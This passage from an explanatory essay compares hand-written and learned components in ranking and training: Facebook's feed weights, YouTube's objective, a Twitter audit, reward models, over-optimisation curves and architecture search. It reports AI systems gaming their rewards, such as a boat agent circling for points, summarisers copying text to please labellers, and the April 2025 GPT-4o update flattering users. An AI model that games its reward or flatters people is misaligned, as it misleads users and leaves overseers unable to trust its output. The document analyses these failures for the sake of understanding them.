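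Downstream MSI was harder to remove. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the correction would be judged by the metric whose side effects it was meant to fix.

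The partial repair also depended on a learned component, a classifier that identified civic posts. It missed many of them in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, so Facebook staff planned an experiment to remove downstream MSI from all content there. This repair would have been simpler and more reliable because it needed no classifier.

A separate fault came to light in 2019. Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their scores, often by half. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved. The demotion would therefore have had no effect on the posts that were spreading fastest, even if the models and the demotion rule had each worked as intended.

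On the four measures the three faults compare as follows.

| | Reshares and comments rewarded divisive posts | Angry reactions rewarded harmful posts | Uncapped scores defeated demotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No specific warning before launch is on record | Partly, in a staff warning about spam, abuse and clickbait | No |
| Time to detect | Several months, from launch to the surveys and complaints of 2018 | About two years, from 2017 to 2019 | Unknown |
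| Repair cost | A change to the score, then more than two years of tests and negotiation | A change to one number, after more than a year of debate | Not published |
| Durability | Partial, with gaps where the classifier missed posts | Still at zero in October 2021, with no loss of activity | Not published |

The readable half of the system was easy to edit, as Google's engineers would expect, and the staff knew within two years which numbers they wanted to change. The delay came mostly from managers weighing the repair against engagement. Tracing a single post's position may also have become harder. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a message from an employee mourning the loss of an internal tool that explained why a post ranked where it did.

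After the leaks, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that research showed engagement with friends and family to be better for people's well-being than the alternative. Backstrom, by then a vice president, said that any optimisation would be exploited in some ways and that a dedicated team worked to limit this. Stone's point about history is reasonable, but it does not address the narrower claim in the staff memos that the weights rewarded outrage and so encouraged publishers to produce more of it.

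The record does not show that Facebook should have returned to time order. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Social Media Today, engagement fell sharply and people hid 50% more posts. In May an employee who summarised the evidence described support for ranking as nearly universal, but argued that it had a hidden drawback. If ranking keeps dull posts out of sight, people can add near-strangers as friends without having to see their dull posts, and friendship on the site comes to mean less. Other employees disagreed with him in the comments.

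### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube changed its objective in 2012, six years before Facebook did. Its recommendations had favoured videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and it switched to watch time. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. One has a sensational thumbnail and gets 50 clicks, and its viewers watch for one minute on average. The other gets only 20 clicks, but its viewers watch for five minutes on average. The old objective would favour the first video, while the new one would favour the second because people watch it for 100 minutes in total, compared with 50 for the first.

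Three of the company's engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained in 2016 how a network could learn this objective. They trained it to tell clicked from unclicked videos, and weighted each clicked example by the time the user had watched. The odds that the network learns for a video then approximately equal its expected minutes per showing, 0.05 for the sensational video and 0.1 for the other. The final ranking was a simple function of this estimate, and staff kept adjusting the function after live tests.

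Ranking by watch time fixed the clickbait problem but created another, because a video can hold people's attention even if they aren't glad they watched it. YouTube later added surveys of viewer satisfaction to its ranking. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning content that came close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos promoting fake miracle cures. As at Facebook, people had to add terms to the objective for qualities the first version had left out.

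The strongest public accusation was that the objective led viewers step by step to extremist videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Anyone who had seen a misleading thumbnail could have foreseen the flaw in ranking by views, and the repair for it held. About seven years passed before the later problem led to the 2019 change. The cost of either repair is not public, and it remains disputed how much of the demand for extreme videos the ranking created.

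### Auditing Twitter's feed

Facebook's staff could compare feeds from inside the company, but Milli and colleagues devised a way to compare Twitter's feeds from outside. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The study later appeared in PNAS Nexus.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform. A browser extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological slant,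 any hostility toward the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The table shows the difference between the ranked feed and the time-ordered one in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied within the time-ordered feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
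| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the newest. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for politics. Four of the five main hypotheses held. The fifth was that readers would feel happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because a company would presumably keep an algorithm that pleased people. They did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results were similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets.

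The team then tried people's own ratings as the objective. It scored the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this. Both trials had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, and the researchers had not planned either trial in advance.

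The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling. The larger uncertainty is whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and others, who replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for some users and found no significant change in hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months. This null result is serious, but the experiments changed the feeds of individual users while publishers and politicians kept posting for everybody else. They therefore could not detect the mechanism that Facebook's staff had described, in which the ranking weights change what people write.

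The pattern on X seems to have outlasted the 2023 system, though the newer evidence is thinner. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 personal values and compared each person's algorithmic feed with a feed of the accounts they followed. It found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the user's values. Like the Twitter audit, the study compares two feeds at one time. It does not test whether changing the algorithm would change anyone's opinions. The team also built a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's stated values, and acknowledges that this could create an echo chamber.

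Foresight was good in Twitter's case, at least among outsiders, who wrote down the effects they expected in testable terms before measuring them. But their audit came seven years after Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, and it led to no repair on the platform that could be scored. X has since made inspection somewhat easier. In August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, it released more of its ranking configuration and announced a feature that tells users whether the ranking systems have affected their account or posts.

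### Facebook's downranking failure

In 2022 the technology site The Verge reported on an internal account of a different kind of failure at Facebook. In October 2021 engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged should have ranked lower, but their views had risen by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They traced it to a 2019 change that had had no noticeable effect for two years. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called it a software bug and said that it had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics.

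If Meta's description is right, the case is little evidence against learned ranking. Engineers write the instructions that demote a post in ordinary code, which can contain a fault that has no effect until conditions change. EdgeRank could have failed in the same way. Meta's earlier problem with demotions, the uncapped scores, also arose in the arithmetic around the models.

A learned ranker may still have lengthened the search for the cause. When views of flagged posts rise, engineers have to consider whether users' behaviour has changed, a retrained model has shifted its predictions, a classifier is missing more posts, or the demotion is broken. These causes look the same on a chart of views, and none produces an error message. EdgeRank would have left fewer possible causes to check. This is only an inference, since Meta did not publish the steps of its investigation, and a surge that comes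 and goes is hard to trace in any large system.

Nobody foresaw the fault in Meta's code, and it went unnoticed for about two years, although the harm seems to have been visible soon after it began. The repair took about another five months, at a cost Meta did not disclose, and the company said it resolved the problem. Staff had every reason to fix this fault but did not know where to look, whereas in the angry-reaction case they had known for more than a year which number to change and lacked permission to change it.

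## Reward models in place of written reward functions

Facebook's ranking formula scored posts that other people had written, and publishers took months to learn what it favoured. In reinforcement learning, the score directly changes the program that receives it. This program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase that reward. If the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want, the agent learns through training to exploit the gap, without any outsider having to discover it.

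A written reward function is a formula that a person designs from things the program can measure, such as points or speed. Chatbot developers now usually train a reward model instead, a network fitted to human judgements that scores another model's outputs.

### Written rewards for boats and cars

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a much-cited failure of a written reward. The boat-racing video game CoastRunners gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, though most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. Their trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them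 as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later attributed the case to shaping rewards, which are small rewards given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. They can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the reward for a move is the change in value. Suppose the start of the course has a value of 0, the lagoon 40 and the finish 100. A boat that leaves the lagoon for a spot with a value of 50 gains 10 and loses 10 when it returns, so circling gains nothing. Anyone who understands why the boat circled can work out this fix on paper.

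The team could also have predicted the loop without inspecting a network's weights, because it follows from the scoring rule and the layout of the targets. They did not, partly because the game's designers had written the rule for human players. Once the agent was running, a short look at the screen was enough to see the problem.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. At least 13 rewarded behaviour that the designers associated with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. It is easy to think of a situation where each of these heuristics is bad advice. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a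 pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for such formulas, and a developer can run several of them before training anything. One asks how much risk the formula accepts. As an invented example, suppose a car earns 10 for completing a trip, loses 100 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, driving is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

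which is above zero whenever p is below 1 in 11. A car trained on this formula would rather drive than stay parked even if it crashed on one trip in twelve. Raising the crash penalty to 100,000 moves the limit to about one trip in 10,000, which may still be far too many. No reward model allows a calculation this simple.

Knox and colleagues tested published formulas for unsafe shaping, disagreement with human judgements of which drive is better, and excessive tolerance of risk. Most of the formulas, and sometimes all of them, failed these tests. The review covers flaws in research designs and does not count accidents. It also found that designers commonly tuned their formulas by trial and error, changing the reward after watching what a trained agent did. Although anyone could in principle check a written formula, these had often gone unchecked, and for the ten papers they studied most closely,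 Knox and colleagues usually had to write to the researchers to establish the full reward function.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can recognise some goals when they see them achieved but cannot easily write them as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which are hard to define in terms of a robot's sensors. The paper's method, developed at OpenAI and DeepMind, builds on earlier work that learned rewards from human comparisons, but this method was the first to make the idea practical for large neural networks.

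Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in a simulated world and updates its policy to earn more predicted reward. The program shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A separate network, the reward model, adjusts its weights to fit the choices made so far.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

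P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the agent is learning a backflip, and the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. P depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same result. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

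The training error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The error is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they chose B. In the second case, training moves the weights so that B's score rises relative to A's. Repeating this over hundreds or thousands of pairs teaches the network to score quality without a hand-written rule.

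The plain formula handles human mistakes badly. If the model scores A 10 points above B, the formula puts the chance that a person chooses B at about 1 in 22,000, so one careless click on B produces an error of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps B's chance at 5% or higher, so the same click produces an error of only about 3.

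The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the agent did. On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the task's real reward, perhaps because people's choices gave credit for partial progress that the official score ignored. The team also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, which is early evidence that such weaknesses exist. When Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback in 2016 as one remedy for cases like the boat, they had already warned that a reward computed by a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

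### Copied summaries and a flipped sign

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to text, where the available written rewards were weak. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier researchers who had concluded that training a model on ROUGE alone can make its summaries worse.

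Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, and asked paid labellers to pick the best of four texts. They trained a reward model r on the choices and then trained the language model to earn a modified reward:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its text, and ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to the same text. The second term is a hand-written penalty for drifting away from ordinary English. For news summaries β was 0.1, so a summary that training had made 20 times as likely lost 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3 points. In a test that used a sentiment classifier as the reward and left out the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The team also wrote a rule that gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break near its end, so the learned reward still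 had hand-designed parts around it.

Training a model to continue a story in a cheerful tone took only 5,000 human choices. Labellers preferred its continuations to those of a model trained against an existing classifier of product reviews in 77% of cases. A model trained on 60,000 choices between summaries copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. But when they compared the model with a program that copied the first three sentences of the source, they preferred the program's summaries in 55% of the Reddit cases and 60% of the news cases.

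Copying did help accuracy. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written examples, which paraphrased badly and swapped names. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers had told them to penalise errors and repetition, and had not thought to mention copying. The reward model fitted the labellers' judgements well, but those judgements did not reflect what the researchers cared about.

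A written reward would not have exposed this. On the news articles, ROUGE also rated the three copied opening sentences above the summaries from the model trained on human-written ones, with average scores of 31.6 and 31.1. The team saw the problem only when they counted how much text came straight from the source.

The other failure that Ziegler and colleagues reported came from a bug they introduced while reorganising their code. It flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text labellers would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, because the penalty for drifting from English would have become a bonus. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English. Labellers on the cheerful-tone task had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening it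 was given was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had ended. It was a silent bug, one that gives wrong results without crashing the program or producing an error message. Labellers were in a position to notice it. In their September 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, would have allowed a labeller to halt the training.

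The mistake was in ordinary code and would have reversed a written reward just as easily, but its effect on the model's output depended on the reward being learned. A summariser trained on ROUGE with the sign reversed would probably have produced harmless text that had no words in common with the reference. The reversed reward model instead rewarded the kind of text labellers had most strongly rejected, which it had learned to recognise well.

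### How far developers can push a reward model

A reward model is accurate on texts like those it was trained on. As the policy changes to earn more reward, its texts become less and less like these, and at some point a higher score no longer means the text is better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures when this over-optimisation begins.

Paying people to judge every stage of every training run would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against a small model, the proxy, and used the gold model to track the answers' real quality.

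They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, the same measure that Chen and colleagues used to hold recommendation lists in place. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

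KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R fitted these curves, where α and β are constants estimated from the data:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The α term describes the early gain from optimisation, and the β term describes the damage that grows with distance. The table shows the best-of-n curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

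| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), here 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising roughly linearly with d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Halving β would double both the peak quality and the value of d at which it occurs.

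The curve lets developers foresee the failure, which they could not do in the boat race. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction by running the experiment up to 60,000. The prediction held. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the team could estimate the peak for different sizes. A developer can fit the curve on runs that take little compute, estimate where the peak will be and stop there. Other kinds of reward failure may be harder to extrapolate to, because behaviour can change abruptly. Gao and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who found such changes in some reinforcement learning environments.

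Several of their other findings affect what a developer can do about the decline. A larger reward model postponed it. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000, because with fewer the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty on drift like the one Ziegler and colleagues used had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their own settings. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and reached its peak at about the same distance.

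Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If α and β stay the same, splitting the distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final score. With β = 0.2, d = 4 and four rounds, the gain is 0.2 × 4 × 1.39, or about 1.1. The formula cannot hold for very large k, and the team did not test it.

### Noise, length and the supply of comparisons

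Gao and colleagues separated two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores, one of which is noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus a random error that varies just as much, half of any rise in the proxy score is real and half is error. Such noise makes optimization less efficient but never makes the answers worse, so it cannot explain a fall in the gold score.

The fall probably comes from cues that stop working outside the training data. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may almost always be better, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any the labellers saw, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report that in related experiments, optimised models gave very long answers where a short one would have been better. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts, but here optimisation pushes the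 policy towards answers that exploit the shortcut.

Methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging the answers in place of people. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length, the obvious fix once that cue was identified, changed the trade-off between quality and drift but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. As with the image classifiers, training still found other cues after one was no longer rewarded.

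Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is below log M, the developer has enough comparisons to optimise further. If K is above it, more optimisation brings no gain and risks a decline. The rule also gives the number of comparisons needed for a given improvement. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which multiplies the gain by √2, about 1.4.

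They tested the rule with a 70-billion-weight model as the gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit that proxy slightly better than the formula did. The experiments show convincingly that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but give only weak evidence about which slowly growing curve is right. The team chose among ready-made answers instead of training a policy, and left tests with human judges to future work.

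All of these curves measure the distance between a reward model and the judge that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues point out that what judges choose can also differ from what people actually want, and that their set-up cannot detect this difference. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. The copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues found are another case. A curve of this kind would not have revealed the problem, because the labellers liked copying and any gold model trained on their choices would have rewarded it too. The best-documented failure of a chatbot's reward was also of this kind.

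### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first statement.

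OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and people set the relative weight of each. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

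OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
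| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Both signals are the same in every row, and neither has to malfunction. The calculation works like Facebook's weighted sum, with approval of a chatbot's answer in place of a like.

Four kinds of check stood between the update and the public.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
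| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It had no signal that would show flattery in enough detail |
| Safety tests | No block on the release | They mostly concerned harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers |

The user trial was the weakest of these safeguards because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in a trial. Only an independent measure can reveal that a score has been over-optimised, and the expert testers provided OpenAI's only such measure. OpenAI later wrote that launching despite the testers' doubts "was the wrong call".

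OpenAI knew before the failure that sycophancy was a risk, but its release process included no test for it. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see a model deployed with goals so clearly different from the company's own.

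OpenAI detected the problem quickly. After watching early usage over the weekend, it concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that the old model was back for free users and would return for paying users later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

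The cause is less certain than the timeline. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its second account, it blamed several changes and described this as an early assessment. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. His comparison cannot settle the cause, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday as a stopgap. Even the people who trained the model could only say which changes had probably contributed. To establish more, they would have had to retrain it with each change removed in turn.

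A week after the release, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. No later update could yet have shown whether these measures would work.

### Written and learned rewards on the four measures

The cases range in scale from a video game to a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the table indicates where the difficulty lay in each case but does not score them.

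| | Circling boat (written reward) | Copied summaries (reward model) | Flipped sign (code around a reward model) | Flattering GPT-4o (several weighted signals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No, though the scoring rule was readable | No | No | Partly, described in the Model Spec but not tested |
| Time to detect | Not published, but obvious on screen | After training, by counting copied sentences | At the end of the training run | About two days after full release |
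| Repair cost | Not published | New labels and a changed way of collecting them | Not published, probably a small edit and a new run | A prompt edit, then a rollback of about 24 hours |
| Durability | Not reported | Not tested in the paper | Not reported | Flattering version withdrawn, new checks untested |

Failures should be easier to foresee with written rewards, because a developer can run Knox and colleagues' checks on a formula before training starts, though the driving papers suggest that developers seldom do. Reward models can't be checked this way. Over-optimisation curves can partly replace the checks, because they show how far a developer can optimise against a reward model, even when nobody knows what will go wrong beyond that point. The curves don't reveal errors that the judges share, such as the copied summaries and the flattery.

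People detected the flattering update much faster than Facebook's reward for outrage, although both objectives included users' approval. This was partly because the update had many users and partly because anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation. A slight preference for long answers, or for agreeing with a user's politics, would have been harder to notice by eye and might have gone undetected past the weekend.

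Repairing a reward, whether written or learned, takes longer than repairing a ranking formula. When Facebook lowers the weight on an angry reaction, the next feed it sorts uses the new weight. A reward is used only during training, so changing it afterwards does not change the trained policy. Even if OpenAI had removed the thumbs signal immediately, the released model would have kept flattering people. Likewise, a boat agent keeps circling after its developers fix the scoring rule, until they retrain it. OpenAI recovered within days because it had kept the previous model and could restore it. That repair did not require understanding what had gone wrong, but it also removed the update's other improvements.

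## Architecture search in place of hand-designed networks

Even with learned features and reward models, developers still had to choose the layout of each network. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) described a shift from designing features, such as SIFT and HOG, to designing architectures, such as the Toronto network and its successors. Deciding how many layers a network should have, how large its filters should be and which layers should connect took expert knowledge and a lot of time. Architecture search uses a program to make these choices.

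### Search space, search method and evaluation

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide architecture search into three parts. People define the search space, which is the set of layouts the program may consider. The search method determines which layouts to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

In one of Zoph and Le's experiments, the program chose each layer's filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and its number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. Each layer therefore had 64 options, and a network of 15 layers had about 10²⁷ possible layouts, not counting the choice of connections. No program can try more than a tiny fraction of these, so the amount of computation per trial matters. Li and Talwalkar estimated it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

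| Evaluation method | What the program does | Processor time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | Trains every candidate to the end | 4 hours |
| Partial training | Trains many candidates briefly and continues with the best | 19 minutes |
| Weight sharing | Trains one large network and lends its weights to every candidate | 0.8 minutes |

Evaluations that use less compute are also less reliable. When Li and Talwalkar trained four layouts found by search, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

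### A controller that writes layouts

Zoph and Le used a controller, a small recurrent network that produces a sequence of choices and takes each choice into account when making the next. For each layer it assigns a probability to every filter height and draws one, then does the same for the width and the number of filters. The program builds the resulting network, trains it for 50 passes on 45,000 photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The cube of that accuracy is the controller's reward, R. The program then adjusts the controller's weights in proportion to

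(R − b) × ∇ log P

where P is the probability that the controller gave to its choices and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose b is 0.70. A layout with 90% accuracy earns 0.9³ = 0.73, so the update makes all its choices slightly more likely. A layout with 85% earns 0.61, and its choices become less likely. The update does not separate the choices that helped from those that did not, so a good filter size in a poor layout loses probability too. Only a large number of samples evens this out.

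Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in total, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. They also changed the set-up by hand several times.

| Set-up | Layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No strides (filter step sizes) or pooling (layers that shrink the image) | 15 | 5.50% |
| Controller also chooses strides | 20 | 6.01% |
| Pooling at layers 13 and 24, layers in blocks of three, smaller filter counts | 39 | 4.47% |
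| The same layout with 40 more filters in every layer | 39 | 3.65% |

A person added the 40 extra filters that brought the network's error below the 3.74% of DenseNet, a hand-designed network. Another version of DenseNet still did better, at 3.46%.

Anyone can read the winning layouts, but the search doesn't record why the controller chose them. Zoph and Le tested the 15-layer network's skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers, by changing them. Removing them all raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, and adding every possible one raised it to 5.56%. So the connections mattered, and the controller's selection was slightly better than having them all. A developer who inherits a searched layout has to run experiments like these to learn what a human designer could have explained.

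### DARTS and its two nested optimisations

Two later searches, which produced the networks NASNet and AmoebaNet, took 2,000 and 3,150 days of graphics processor time. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut this to about four days. Its program searches for a cell, a small graph of operations that developers stack many times to form a network. For each connection in the cell, the program must choose one operation, such as a convolution (a layer of filters) or a skip connection.

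DARTS starts with a blend of all the operations. Each operation o has a number αₒ, and its share of the blend is

share of o = e^αₒ / (sum of e^α over all operations)

The shares always add up to 1. They change smoothly with the α values, so the program can adjust those values by gradient descent, as it does ordinary weights. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

The α values depend on the weights inside the operations, and the weights depend on the α values. Liu and colleagues therefore set up two optimisations, one inside the other:

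minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

The inner optimisation fits the weights w to the training photographs for a given α. The outer optimisation picks the α whose trained weights do best on held-out validation photographs. Completing the inner training before every change to α would take too much computation, so DARTS alternates between one small step on α, using an estimate of the weights after one more training step, and one step on the weights. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the method in this form.

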